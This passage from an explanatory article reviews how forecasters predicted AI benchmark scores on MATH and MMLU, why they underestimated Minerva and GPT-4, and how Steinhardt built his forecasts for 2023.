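Even on 29 June, though, 6.9% understated what existing models could do. Google's researchers tested davinci-002, the latest OpenAI model available to the public, and it scored 19.1%. Nobody had previously published a score for that model. If someone had done so in time, the result would have exceeded the crowd's median even without Minerva.

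The coincidence excuses part of the error for 2022, since nobody could have known in 2021 whether Google would publish on 30 June or 1 July, but it does not excuse the forecasts for later years. Had Google waited until 1 July, Minerva's score of 50.3% would have counted towards June 2023, for which the crowd's median was 21%. That forecast would have been at least 29 points too low, with a year left for someone to raise the score further. Minerva had also passed the 31% forecast for 2024 and was 1.7 points short of the 52% forecast for 2025.

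A forecaster could also have allowed for this kind of jump. Suppose she had thought there was an 80% chance of small improvements and a 20% chance that a large laboratory would make a serious attempt at MATH and score anywhere between 30% and 60%. Her median could still have been 12.7%, but she would have given a score above 50.3% about a 6.5% chance, and Minerva's result would have fallen just inside her 90% interval.

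### Two misses out of four

Two of the four results fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. If the crowd had been calibrated and the four questions independent of each other, each result would have had a 10% chance of doing so, and the chance of two or more misses would have been

$$1 - 0.9^4 - 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^3 = 1 - 0.6561 - 0.2916 \approx 0.052$$

or about 5%. That is unlikely enough to cast doubt on the crowd's calibration, but a calibrated forecaster would have such a year about once in twenty.

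The questions weren't independent, however, so two misses are less surprising than they might seem. The best systems on both MATH and MMLU were large language models, built by a few companies that were all investing heavily in them. If that investment had improved the models unusually quickly or slowly, both scores would probably have been high or low together. The tests also overlap, since MMLU includes several mathematics subjects. The same forecasters answered both questions, so a shared assumption about the pace of language models would have shifted both medians in the same direction.

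In the extreme case where the MATH and MMLU forecasts always miss together, the chance of at least two misses would be 10.9%, about twice as high as for independent questions. That is the 10% chance that this pair misses, plus the 0.9% chance that it doesn't but the CIFAR-10 and Something Something v2 forecasts both do. The real chance is probably between the two figures, because the immediate causes of the two gains were different. Chinchilla improved on Gopher through a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, a finding that came too late to be used for PaLM. Minerva's gains came mostly from training on mathematical text and from voting, which DeepMind didn't use for Chinchilla's MMLU score.

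The MATH result was four times the median forecast, while the MMLU result was less than a fifth above its median. The size of the MATH miss is stronger evidence that the crowd's intervals were too narrow than the fact that the crowd missed on both benchmarks.

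## Why the forecasts missed: the explanations offered in 2022

The crowd may have missed on MATH and MMLU because the progress was hard to foresee, or because the contest produced poor forecasts. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt listed three possible problems with the contest: the prizes were small, Hypermind's software restricted what people could enter, and the participants may not have been skilled enough. He found all three plausible but still thought the progress had been surprising. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, suggested in a comment on the post that people in 2021 knew too little about MATH to justify such narrow forecasts.

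The miss soon drew attention outside forecasting. On 6 July 2022, six days after Minerva's release, a speaker showed Steinhardt's charts to a National Academy committee on automation and the American workforce. On one slide of the talk, *AI progress* (2022), the speaker asked what the combination of "bad benchmarks and bad predictions" meant for the future. Steinhardt returned to the subject later that year in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), a workshop talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. In the abstract, he said he would cover what people should and shouldn't take away from the result, but he did not give his answer there.

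### Small prizes

Steinhardt calculated that the average payout was about $80 per participant for each benchmark, or $20 per date. The payout for forecasting MATH in June 2022 was probably closer to $8, because more of the prize money went to later dates, and few people would read a technical paper for that amount.

Poor pay can't be the whole explanation, since the prizes were the same size for all four benchmarks and the crowd did reasonably well on two of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because scores on those two, CIFAR-10 and the video benchmark, hardly moved. A forecaster who spent two minutes on each and predicted a small gain would have done fine, but the same habit led to a large error on MATH.

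Steinhardt's better evidence is a forecast he bought separately from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. He paid them about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026, half of what the whole Hypermind crowd could win on MATH over four years. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast, which means the group had given a score that high only about a 25% chance even by 2026.

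Samotsvety's forecast was also lower than that of the crowd, whose members were paid less. The crowd's median for June 2025 was 52%, while Samotsvety thought it 75% likely that the 2026 score would be below 50.3%. Higher pay may have led to more careful work, but it didn't make the forecast more accurate.

### A limit on how wide a forecast could be

Hypermind's interface capped the standard deviation, or spread, of each forecast. Lifland complained about the caps in 2021, before anyone knew the results, asking in his notes on the MMLU question, "Why is the max SD so low???" He wrote that the caps seemed arbitrary, varied from question to question, and made both his forecasts and the crowd's much narrower than they should have been.

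After the results came in, he estimated how much difference this had made. For MMLU, he thought there was a 40% chance that with a more flexible interface his 90% interval would have included the result, and perhaps the crowd's would have too. On MATH, he hadn't used all the spread that Hypermind allowed. He would probably have given high scores more weight if he could have combined several curves into one forecast, as Metaculus allows, but he thought there was a 90% chance that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

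A rough calculation shows why the cap mattered more for MMLU. Suppose a forecaster enters a bell curve centred on the crowd's median and wants the actual result to fall exactly at her 95th percentile, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the centre. She needs a standard deviation of

$$\frac{67.5 - 57.1}{1.645} \approx 6.3 \text{ points for MMLU}, \qquad \frac{50.3 - 12.7}{1.645} \approx 22.9 \text{ points for MATH}$$

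A bell curve with a spread of 6.3 points would have been a reasonable forecast for MMLU. It puts about 12% of the probability below 49.8%, the score that Lifland took as the record. But for MATH, a bell curve with a spread of 22.9 points puts 40% of the probability below the existing record of 6.9%, and a record can't fall. Raising the cap would therefore have done little to improve the MATH forecasts. A sensible forecast needed a lopsided shape, with most of the probability slightly above 6.9% and a long tail of higher scores. Lifland had wanted a longer upper tail for one of the computing-power questions but couldn't work out how to enter it.

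The interface restricted individuals more than it restricted the crowd. If Hypermind took a plain average of everyone's distributions, the combined forecast could be much wider than any single one when participants disagreed. If one participant in ten had centred a forecast on 50%, half of each such forecast would lie above 50%, so the crowd would have given scores that high at least a 5% chance. That would have been enough to bring Minerva's result to about the edge of the 90% interval. Hypermind may have used a different formula, but Planned Obsolescence reports that the crowd thought even a score above 20% extremely unlikely, so hardly anyone can have expected a very high score.

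### Were the forecasters good enough?

Anyone could enter the contest, and most questions in Hypermind's other contests are about subjects such as geopolitics. Steinhardt acknowledged that the best forecasters might not have entered, or that their usual skills might not apply to AI benchmarks.

His answer again relied on Samotsvety, which he had picked for its track record and its interest in AI. The group made its forecast in Elicit, a tool that accepted distributions of any shape. None of the three complaints about Hypermind therefore applied. Samotsvety had also finished first among the teams in the first two seasons of INFER, a forecasting tournament that included about 50 professional forecasters in 2021.

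The comparison is imperfect because Samotsvety forecast scores for 2026, while the surprise came in 2022, and nobody asked the group for a 2022 forecast. Steinhardt presumed that 50.3% would have been much further into the tail of such a forecast. That is surely right, but how much further is a guess. Any score reached by 2022 also counts as reached by 2026, so the group's probability for 2022 could have been anything up to the 25% it gave for 2026. For Minerva's result to fall inside a 90% interval for 2022, that probability had to be at least 5%. The group would then have thought that, if a score above 50.3% came by 2026, there was at least a one-in-five chance of its coming by June 2022. That would be surprising for a group with such a low forecast for 2026.

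Lifland is a useful second case because he published his predictions and has a forecasting record. He led INFER's individual leaderboard and was ninth on Metaculus's. His forecast for MATH in June 2022 was even further from the result than the crowd's, and he called it "quite poor". His record makes it hard to attribute this miss to a general lack of skill. However, he was a member of Samotsvety, so his miss and the group's aren't fully independent.

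He also reported that he ranked 70th out of 146 forecasters in the contest's 2022 round, slightly above average, despite missing badly on two questions. (Steinhardt's figure of 60 to 70 participants may be the number who answered each question.) If many entrants had predicted the MATH result, a forecaster who missed it this badly would probably have finished much lower.

Another reader asked whether the contest had met the writer James Surowiecki's conditions for a wise crowd, one of which is that people form their opinions independently. Participants could see the crowd's forecast, so they may have copied it. But Lifland publicly disagreed with that forecast and his own was less accurate, which suggests that copying wasn't the main problem.

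### How little was known about MATH

As far as Evans could remember, the only MATH results available to forecasters came from GPT-2 with extra training and GPT-3 prompted with a few examples. Nobody had combined a stronger model with chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting. The contest closed at the end of September 2021, nine months before Minerva's results showed how well that combination worked.

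A score of 6.9% can also have quite different causes. GPT-2 scored below 15% in nearly every subject and at nearly every level of difficulty. Evans noted that this could happen if the model didn't understand the questions, or if it was too bad at arithmetic to finish them. The second problem might be much quicker to fix. He thought forecasters should have put the chance of an 80% score above 5%, though he admitted he was speaking with hindsight.

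He also suggested a reason to expect sudden jumps in mathematics performance. Once a model can reliably do two-digit arithmetic or elementary algebra, many problems become solvable at once. Suppose a typical problem takes eight steps and a single mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 75% of the time solves 0.75⁸, or 10%, of them. At 92% per step, it solves 0.92⁸, or 51%. Accuracy on final answers would stay close to zero until the steps became fairly reliable, then rise very fast.

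Forecasters could have looked for similar jumps on other benchmarks. Evans's example was LAMBADA, a test in which a model has to guess the last word of a passage. The best score on it went from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. This is remarkably close to what happened on MATH:

| | Starting score | Later score | Growth in the ratio of right to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, within a year | 7.3% | 49% | about 12-fold |
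| MATH, March 2021 to June 2022 | 6.9% | 50.3% | about 14-fold |
| MATH, the crowd's median for June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | about 2-fold |

Lifland accepted the criticism. He wrote that he hadn't given enough weight to how often scores rise quickly on new language benchmarks, citing SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests on which models passed the human score in about a year and a half. He had also underestimated how many easy improvements remained, and how many people would look for them after GPT-3 made language models popular. Minerva is a good example of such an improvement, since it mainly combined an existing model with more mathematical text and repeated sampling.

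However, two examples are too few to show how often such jumps happen, and people remember the benchmarks that models solved quickly but forget the ones where scores barely moved for years. Evans proposed plotting the history of many benchmarks to find out how common jumps are, and Lifland had not seen a thorough version of this when he wrote his retrospective in July 2022. Even rare jumps would have mattered to the forecasts. If the forecasters had thought that only one new benchmark in twenty rises as fast as LAMBADA did, they would have had to assign about 5% probability to a score near 50%.

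This is the most convincing of the four explanations because it accounts for both the size of the MATH miss and why well-paid forecasters with good tools made the same mistake. It explains the MMLU miss less well. Forecasters had more evidence there, including a large gain from GPT-3's size, and the limit on spread may have caused some of the error.

Matthew Barnett, who had written the Metaculus question on MATH, made the argument more bluntly. In April 2022, he and Besiroglu had offered, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, to bet up to $1,000 against rapid progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. They listed seven milestones and offered to bet that AI would reach at most one by the start of 2026, at even odds, or by the start of 2030, at three-to-one odds in their favour. One milestone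 was a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator.

After Minerva, Barnett downloaded the dataset and read the problems. Until then he had relied on the word of people who called it difficult, including its creators, and on hand-picked examples in blog posts. He found that many problems only required putting numbers into a standard formula, and later estimated that about 80% did. He also realised that the 6.9% record came from a version of GPT-2, and that nobody had given a larger model the same extra training. He mainly concluded that MATH was surprisingly easy, rather than that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics.

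He was right that the old record was a poor guide to what larger models could do, as davinci-002's score had shown. But the problems were "easy" only in a limited sense. One of the university students who tried a sample solved fewer than half, and even the largest PaLM, before its mathematical training, did little better than GPT-2. The problems were routine for someone who had practised that sort of mathematics, but the big models of 2021 had mostly not been trained on it.

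Someone betting against Barnett drew the opposite lesson from the same facts, arguing that if better prompts and cleaner data could bring out so much ability, existing models had been more capable than anyone realised. That was a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. Barnett replied that he had learned little from the result because he already believed language models could do simple formula problems. They disagreed because they had started with different beliefs. A forecaster who thought in 2021 that models couldn't do such problems had to raise her estimate of what AI could already do, even if she didn't change her view of how fast it was improving.

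### Would AI researchers have done worse?

Steinhardt argued that the typical machine-learning researcher would probably have been even more wrong than the crowd. He used this partly to defend the forecasters, reasoning that if they had beaten the experts, they were not missing obvious specialist knowledge.

He acknowledged that no researchers had registered forecasts that could settle the matter, and offered indirect evidence. In 2021 he had thought the crowd's MATH forecasts were too high. He believed he expected somewhat faster progress than most of his colleagues, and some of his students thought the difference was large. He also mentioned the complaint that MATH was pointlessly hard.

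The evidence for this is thin. Steinhardt's own view from 2021 was too vague to score. The comparison with his colleagues is an impression, and his students were judging mostly from the same circle of researchers. The complaint about MATH came from one person, or perhaps a few. In 2023, Planned Obsolescence looked for advance predictions by other researchers and found none.

Two surveys give some support to Steinhardt's claim, since they suggest that researchers tended to underestimate language models. In 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning experts when AI would reach a range of milestones. According to Planned Obsolescence, they were reasonably well calibrated overall, but progress was faster than they expected in language and slower in games and robotics. In a second survey in mid-2022, experts expected it to take years before AI could write an essay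 for a high-school history class. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do so within months. But neither survey covered MATH or MMLU, or compared the experts with a crowd of forecasters. In a tournament later in 2022, experts did better than generalist forecasters on both benchmarks.

The claim about MATH also matters less than it seems for June 2022. The crowd's median was 37.6 points too low. A researcher who expected no progress would have forecast 6.9% and been 43.4 points too low. The typical researcher could therefore have been worse than the crowd by at most 5.8 points, which is small compared with the error they shared. The difference could be larger for the later dates, since a researcher who expected little progress by 2025 would have been far below the crowd's 52%.

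Steinhardt invited researchers who wanted to "defend their honor" to register forecasts for the following year.

### Did safety fall behind?

Progress on CIFAR-10, the contest's only measure of a safety property, fell short of the forecasts. Steinhardt called this "somewhat worrying" because it suggested that AI capabilities were improving quickly while safety improved slowly. A later forum post cited the contest as an isolated but illustrative sign that safety research wasn't keeping up.

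The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence because it fell inside the crowd's 90% interval. Even if the crowd had judged the benchmark perfectly, the result would have had an even chance of falling below the median forecast.

The four results divide more naturally into language and vision. Scores on the two language benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, rose far more than the crowd expected. Scores on the two vision benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and Something Something v2, ended within four points of its forecasts. Something Something v2, which uses video, measures ability rather than safety, yet its score only just beat the median forecast. Large language models had made unusual gains, but they weren't behind the records for pictures and video. That explains the pattern without any general gap between ability and safety.

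Robustness researchers still had reason to be disappointed by how little the CIFAR-10 record had improved. Testing whether safety in general was falling behind would require several safety benchmarks, preferably including some for language models, which were improving so fast.

### How people changed their minds about the future

Some readers took the miss as a warning about AI as a whole. One commented under *AI forecasting one year in* that the post had made them "more doomy about AI risk" than any other on the forum LessWrong that year, though "perhaps for no particularly good reason". This reader was disturbed that careful people had given an event a tiny chance and it had then happened. A mathematician hoped that the profession would last at least another decade, and was surprised that Metaculus's forecast for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had barely moved.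 Someone else replied that the forecast had gone from ten years away to seven, a cut of 30%.

Lifland moved his median for the gold medal from 2047 to 2033. He changed his mind less about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. His probability of it arriving by 2036 rose from slightly more than 10% to about 20%, and his median moved from about 2060 to around 2050. The MATH result was one reason, along with other people's arguments and second thoughts about why he had been sceptical.

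A reader told Lifland that, since the forecasts had all erred in the same direction, human-level AI would probably also come sooner than expected. Lifland warned against reading too much into a few data points. He cited Dillon's review of Metaculus, which had found weak evidence of the opposite error. He thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average question in that review, but not enough to strongly outweigh its findings.

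His caution was reasonable, especially because the two misses had overlapping causes. It is also unclear how to use a score on school mathematics to estimate when AI will transform the economy. Lifland acknowledged this, describing his method as a brittle, intuitive adjustment based on how surprised he felt. He had no clear model of which abilities AI still lacked, and he suspected very few people did.

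Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy known for a long report on when transformative AI might arrive, also shortened her timelines in 2022. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She listed seven reasons, roughly in order of importance, and put unexpectedly fast progress on benchmarks sixth. She was unsure how much it should count, and thought she might be giving it too little weight. Her main reason was that she now thought AI could transform the world once it had automated most AI research, without first automating nearly everything else.

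Barnett was badly wrong about a benchmark but changed his broader forecast only slightly. Two people had accepted his bet. Tomás B. put up $500 against $500 for the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger put up $1,500 against $500 for 2030. Soon after Minerva, Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, but he brought his median date for AGI forward by only a few years.

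A bigger change followed in December, when Barnett (2022), in *Updating my AI timelines*, gave a median of 2047 for transformative AI and a most likely date of around 2035. He defined transformative AI by the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or an event of similar importance. His reasons included his experience with ChatGPT, a model he had built that gave a median of 2037, and a lower estimate of the delay from regulation. He did not list MATH among his reasons, but he wrote that he had overestimated how hard it would be for language models to reason reliably through many steps.

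Barnett conceded the bet in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, both well before the first deadline. By then Barnett was surprised that so few people had taken it, since anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen how poor his predictions were. He still denied that losing it meant transformative AI was only a few years away. He said that over two years his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, while his median date for AI that radically changes human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047.

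## July 2022: new forecasts for 2023 and the reasoning behind them

Steinhardt soon took up his own invitation to researchers and forecast the best MATH and MMLU scores on 30 June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* dates these forecasts to 17 July 2022. He developed them in a one-hour meeting with his research group and published the arithmetic behind them. The group listed everything that might matter, looked up facts, made first forecasts, argued about them and revised them. Steinhardt credits most of the ideas to five colleagues, including Collin Burns and Jean-Stanislas Denain, who had helped write the original Hypermind questions.

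The group had far more information than the forecasters of 2021. They could use the paper on Minerva, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, to examine what contributed to its score and ask which of those factors someone would improve within a year.

### Extending the trend on MATH

The simplest approach was to extend the past rate of progress. The best score was 6.9% on 5 March 2021 and 50.3% on 30 June 2022, a gain of 43.4 points. Steinhardt put this at 2.9 points a month, which over another year gives

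$$50.3 + 12 \times 2.9 = 85.1\%$$

His rate is slightly too high, probably because he counted 15 months between the two dates. They are almost 16 months apart, so the gain was about 2.7 points a month and the forecast should have been about 83%.

A bigger problem is that the trend rests on two data points. The record didn't move between them until it rose by 43.4 points in a day. If Google had published the same score in early January 2022, the same calculation would have given a rise of 4.3 points a month and a forecast of more than 100% for a year later.

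Steinhardt didn't take 85.1% literally. He looked at a chart of past scores on several machine-learning benchmarks, from a paper on Dynabench, a platform for building harder tests. Scores often leapt at first and then rose more slowly. On another benchmark he checked, the record went from 67% to 86% within a month or two and then took four months to pass 90%. He guessed that MATH scores would rise 60% as fast as before:

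$$50.3 + 0.6 \times 34.8 \approx 71\%$$

The history supports some slowdown, but not 60% specifically. Using 40% would have given a forecast of 64%, and using 80% would have given 78%. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* later studied how the size of record improvements changes as more records are set. It found a clear pattern in 25 categories of speedrunning, in which people try to finish a video game as fast as possible, but there was too little long-run data on machine-learning benchmarks to reach a conclusion.

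### Adding up possible improvements

The group also tried to list what could raise Minerva's score and by how much. Steinhardt's guesses were:

| Possible change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A better way than majority voting to choose among sampled solutions | 8, perhaps up to 25 |
| More training on mathematical text | about 5 |
| A better-trained version of PaLM | about 4 |
| Better chain-of-thought prompting | 3 to 5, perhaps 10 |
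| A larger model | about 2 |

He also allowed for small gains from cleaner web text and from better ways of splitting text into tokens.

The 4 points for a better-trained PaLM come from a short calculation. PaLM, like Gopher, had too many parameters for the amount of text Google trained it on. From a chart in the PaLM paper, Steinhardt judged that Chinchilla did about as well as a PaLM-style model four times its size. Going from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, an 8.7-fold increase, had added about 7 points to Minerva's MATH score. If every increase by the same factor adds the same number of points, a fourfold increase is worth

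$$7 \times \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 8.7} \approx 4.5 \text{ points}$$

Steinhardt called it about 4. He thought this change would be expensive and might not happen.

The guess about mathematical training relied more on intuition. Google had collected 38.5 billion tokens for Minerva but trained the largest model on only 26 billion, less than one pass through the collection. The smallest model was trained on 164 billion. Google could therefore train the largest model for longer without new text. New text was scarce, since the group estimated that arXiv held about 10 billion words of mathematics, or 20 billion tokens, and Minerva's collection already included 21 billion tokens from arXiv. The remaining options were textbooks, cleaner versions of the existing text, and computer-generated mathematical writing.

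Minerva's researchers had already tried giving their smallest model extra training on MATH's training problems, which the contest's rules allowed, but its best score afterwards was 13.4%, down from 14.1%. The same training raised the smallest PaLM from 1.5% to 5.6%, so the problems seem to have added little for a model already trained on so much mathematics.

If prompting is counted as 4 points, the moderate guesses in the table add up to 23 points. Steinhardt used them to make a forecast that applied only if Google or another large organisation tried to improve on Minerva. His median forecast was a gain of 21 points (a score of about 71%), with a 25th percentile of 14 points (about 64%) and an 80th percentile of 28 points (about 78%).

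Adding gains together like this can overestimate the total, because a problem already solved by better voting can't be solved again by longer training. It can also underestimate the total when changes help each other, as mathematical training and voting had done for Minerva. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt reviewed his reasoning and found that he had also estimated the benefit of a larger model as if developers would train it on the same amount of text, when they usually train larger models on more.

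The median of 71% matches the discounted trend almost exactly, but the two methods weren't independent, so the match is weaker confirmation than it seems. Steinhardt chose a fairly mild slowdown because he thought many easy improvements remained, and these were the same improvements he had just added up.

### Correct answers that voting missed

The figure of up to 25 points for better voting comes from an experiment with the middle-sized Minerva, which has 62 billion parameters. The model scored 27.6% with one solution per problem and 43.4% with a vote among 256 solutions. Yet on 84.5% of the problems, at least one of the 256 solutions had the correct answer.

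Some of those solutions reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Minerva's researchers read cases where the vote was wrong and only one solution had the right answer, and estimated that about 30% of these solutions were badly reasoned. After removing such cases, they estimated that more than 68% of problems had at least one genuine solution. Steinhardt guessed that the true figure was in the low to mid 70s, which is plausible. On 41% of all problems, the vote missed a correct answer that some solution had, and removing 30% of those problems lowers the overall share to 72%. The largest Minerva scored about 7 points higher than the middle one, so he estimated that it could produce a correct solution to around 80% of the problems.

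So a perfect method of choosing among the solutions would have raised the score by 25 points or more without any new model. It wouldn't have needed to choose from all 256 solutions. On 64.9% of the problems, the correct answer was among the middle model's five most common answers.

But someone still had to find such a method, and one obvious candidate worked poorly. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* reports that submitting the solution to which the model gave the highest probability scored 23.8%, compared with 21.8% for a single randomly sampled solution and 42.0% for voting in the same test.

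A better candidate was a verifier, a model trained to tell good solutions from bad ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a verifier had raised GPT-3's score by about 20 points. Steinhardt doubted that one would be easy to build for MATH, where the problems are much more varied, and he wasn't sure that researchers would seriously try within a year.

The group also estimated that miscalculations caused about 30% of Minerva's remaining errors, or 15 points of the score, and Steinhardt thought these errors would be fairly easy to fix. That seems optimistic, because a calculator had added only 4 points to PaLM's score on GSM8K, and correcting the arithmetic doesn't help if the rest of the solution is wrong. Steinhardt acknowledged that the problems Minerva still got wrong were harder than the ones it already solved.

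### The chance of no progress

All of these gains depended on somebody publishing a better system. To estimate the chance that nobody would, Steinhardt counted the language models that had set records across a broad range of tests since the start of 2019. He found six, or about 1.7 a year: GPT-2, GPT-3, UnifiedQA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM.

He then used a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for how often events occur if they arrive independently at a steady average rate. If the average is λ a year, the chance of exactly *k* in a given year is

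$$\Pr(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

For *k* = 0 this is e^(−λ), so the chance of a year without a new record-setting language model was e^(−1.7), or 18%. Steinhardt had no good count of large projects aimed specifically at mathematics, so he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year.

| Type of paper | Average per year | None | One | Two | More than two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setting language model | 1.7 | 18% | 31% | 26% | 25% |
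| Large mathematics project | 1.1 | 33% | 37% | 20% | 10% |

If the two types of paper were independent, the chance of a year with neither would be 0.18 × 0.33, or 6%. Steinhardt thought they would tend to appear together because both depend on how much laboratories invest in language models, which raises the chance of neither appearing. A new language model might also fail to beat Minerva, either because its developers didn't test it on MATH or because they left out some of Minerva's methods. He settled on a 12% chance of no significant progress, meaning a gain of 5 points or less.

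The weak part of this calculation is its assumption of a steady rate. Three of the six models appeared between December 2021 and April 2022, after a gap of a year and a half. If he had used only the previous twelve months, the rate would have been 3 a year and the chance of no new models 5%. Six models are too few to show whether the pace had increased, but the money going into language models was a reason to think it had.

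### From four estimates to one forecast

Steinhardt combined these estimates by intuition and adjusted the result upward because he had underestimated progress before. His first forecast for MATH had a median of 71% and gave a 12% chance of a score below 55%. That 12% reflects the Poisson calculation, since 55% is about 5 points above Minerva's score.

A stricter combination would have given a slightly lower median. With a 12% chance of no real progress, the other 38 points of probability below the median must come from the forecast that assumed someone would try, which has a weight of 88%. The overall median is therefore the 43rd percentile of that forecast, or roughly 69%. Steinhardt kept 71%, in effect adding 2 points to correct for his past pessimism.

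He then looked at Metaculus, where the crowd had a median of 74% and gave a score above 83% a one-in-four chance. He moved towards it:

| Percentile | First forecast | Percentile | After looking at Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12th | 55% | 10th | 55% |
| 33rd | 63% | 33rd | 66% |
| 50th | 71% | 50th | 73% |
| 80th | 80% | 80th | 84% |
| 90th | 89% | 90th | 90% |

Steinhardt's final forecast spanned 35 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles, for a date less than a year away. The Hypermind crowd's 2021 range for 2025, four years ahead, was narrower, at about 20 points. Steinhardt gave plenty of weight both to a score close to Minerva's and to one matching the better students who had tried the test.

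### MMLU: adding Minerva to Chinchilla

More laboratories had tested their models on MMLU, and scores had risen more evenly, so the group relied mainly on the trend. Few-shot scores had gone from 43.9% for GPT-3 in July 2020 to 60.0% for Gopher in December 2021 and 67.5% for Chinchilla in March 2022. The pace varied a lot with the period chosen. It was about one point a month up to Gopher and at least two afterwards. Steinhardt used 1.2 points a month, which is also the average over the whole period. He expected a milder slowdown than on MATH, because MMLU was past its first big jump, and assumed that progress would continue at 75% of its former pace:

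$$12 \times 1.2 \times 0.75 = 10.8 \text{ points}$$

The group also noticed that Chinchilla and Minerva were good at different parts of the test. Minerva's researchers had tried it on the 19 of the 57 subjects that cover science, technology, engineering and mathematics. It scored 75.0% on them, against 54.9% for Chinchilla. If a single system could match Minerva on these subjects and Chinchilla on the rest, its overall score would rise by

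$$(75.0 - 54.9) \times \frac{19}{57} = 6.7 \text{ points}$$

That would take the record from 67.5% to 74.2%. Most of the gain depended on voting, because Minerva's 75.0% came from a vote over 16 solutions to each question. Without voting, Minerva scored 63.9%, and with that score the combination would add only 3 points.

Nobody had built such a system. Minerva belonged to Google and Chinchilla to DeepMind, so at least one of the two companies would have to train a new model. Steinhardt gave this a 65% chance.

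He also considered a few smaller improvements. Further work on mathematics and science might add 3 points, about half as many as Minerva had added, and writing out steps might help in other subjects. He gave a 20% chance that systems that look up facts while answering would advance significantly and be used on MMLU. He saw extra training, which had once raised GPT-3's score by 10 points, as another easy gain, though the contest's rules excluded training on MMLU's own questions.

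Steinhardt treated 74.2% as the score models had already reached "in some sense". Adding about 5 points for the smaller improvements gave 79%, and adding 10.8 for the trend instead gave 85%. With no slowdown, the trend gave 89%. He leaned towards a median of 83%, then lowered it to 82% to allow for the 18% chance that no new record-setting language model would appear.

The 85% estimate counts some progress twice. Combining the strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva would itself have been part of the coming year's progress, so the trend should start from the real record of 67.5%, which gives 78%. The estimate also allowed too little time for progress, because Chinchilla's score was already more than three months old and June 2023 was 15 months after it. At 75% of the old pace, 15 months would add 13.5 points, for a score of 81%. The two errors nearly cancel, and the median of 82% is reasonable.

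His full forecast put the 18th percentile at 74%, the 25th at 77% and the 75th at 89%. He therefore gave about a one-in-four chance that a model would roughly match the estimated expert score of 89.8% within a year.

### Three forecasts for the same date

Metaculus had opened its own versions of the questions in early July. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) drew 60 forecasters by the time it closed in June 2025, so the crowd Steinhardt consulted was probably smaller. Metaculus mentioned in the text of its MMLU question that the 2022 result was far outside the earlier forecasters' intervals, so its forecasters had a warning that Hypermind's first entrants had lacked.

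Hypermind also issued new forecasts. The table shows the median forecasts for June 2023 that Steinhardt reported in July 2022, and the Hypermind crowd's original medians.

| Forecaster | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus crowd | 74% | close to 82% |
| Hypermind crowd, renewed in 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Hypermind crowd, original forecast from 2021 | 21% | 63.4% |

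Steinhardt's MATH forecast isn't independent of the Metaculus forecast, since he had adjusted his towards it. He didn't change his MMLU forecast because he found the Metaculus one so similar.

The Hypermind crowd had tripled its median for MATH but was still about 10 points below the others on both benchmarks. Steinhardt wrote that its MMLU figure seemed too low, given that combining Chinchilla's and Minerva's strengths would give 74.2%. His own numbers strongly support this objection, because a 65% chance of that combination would make a score of at least 74.2% more likely than not, and the median then could not be 72.5% even if nothing else improved. Someone could still have defended 72.5% by doubting that a laboratory would combine the two within a year, or by expecting much less from voting.

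The Hypermind forecasters could revise their forecasts until 14 August, four weeks after Steinhardt made his. A commenter on *AI forecasting two years in* suspected that they were less well informed, and that Hypermind's practice of plotting the current record had lowered their guesses. The commenter also asked whether the crowd's figures still included forecasts from 2021 that nobody had updated. Old MMLU forecasts would have lowered the crowd's figure, since the original median of 63.4% was below what Chinchilla had already scored.

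Steinhardt, who would judge unclear cases on MATH, now had his own forecast at stake. He published his percentiles and reasoning in advance, so others could at least check any ruling he made.

For the later dates, Steinhardt mostly relied on Metaculus, treating its forecasts as an approximation of what he would believe if he thought about it for longer. The median Metaculus forecasts for MATH were 83% for June 2024 and 88% for June 2025. The Hypermind crowd had originally forecast 31% and 52%. Steinhardt also made his own forecast for MATH in 2024, with a median of 80.7% and a 95th percentile of 97.5%.

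Metaculus's median forecasts for MMLU were 88% for 2024 and 93% for 2025. Steinhardt was most struck by the 93%, which was above the expert estimate. He took this to mean that the crowd expected a single model to match specialists on written exams in a wide variety of subjects within three years.

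## June 2023: GPT-4, the second results and how they were read

Both records on the second target date came from GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, and in May a version with extra mathematical training scored 69.6% on MATH. The MMLU record had risen by 18.9 points since June 2022 and the MATH record by 19.3. The best system's error rate fell more on MMLU, by 58% compared with 39% on MATH.

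### GPT-4 on MMLU

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a standard few-shot test, with five solved questions in the prompt, in which GPT-4 answered without writing out any working. OpenAI compared its score with those of two Google models built on PaLM. U-PaLM had scored 70.7% in the same kind of test, and Flan-PaLM, which had additional training, had scored 75.2%. Flan-PaLM's score was published in October 2022, about two months after the Hypermind forecasts closed, and was higher than the crowd's renewed median of 72.5%.

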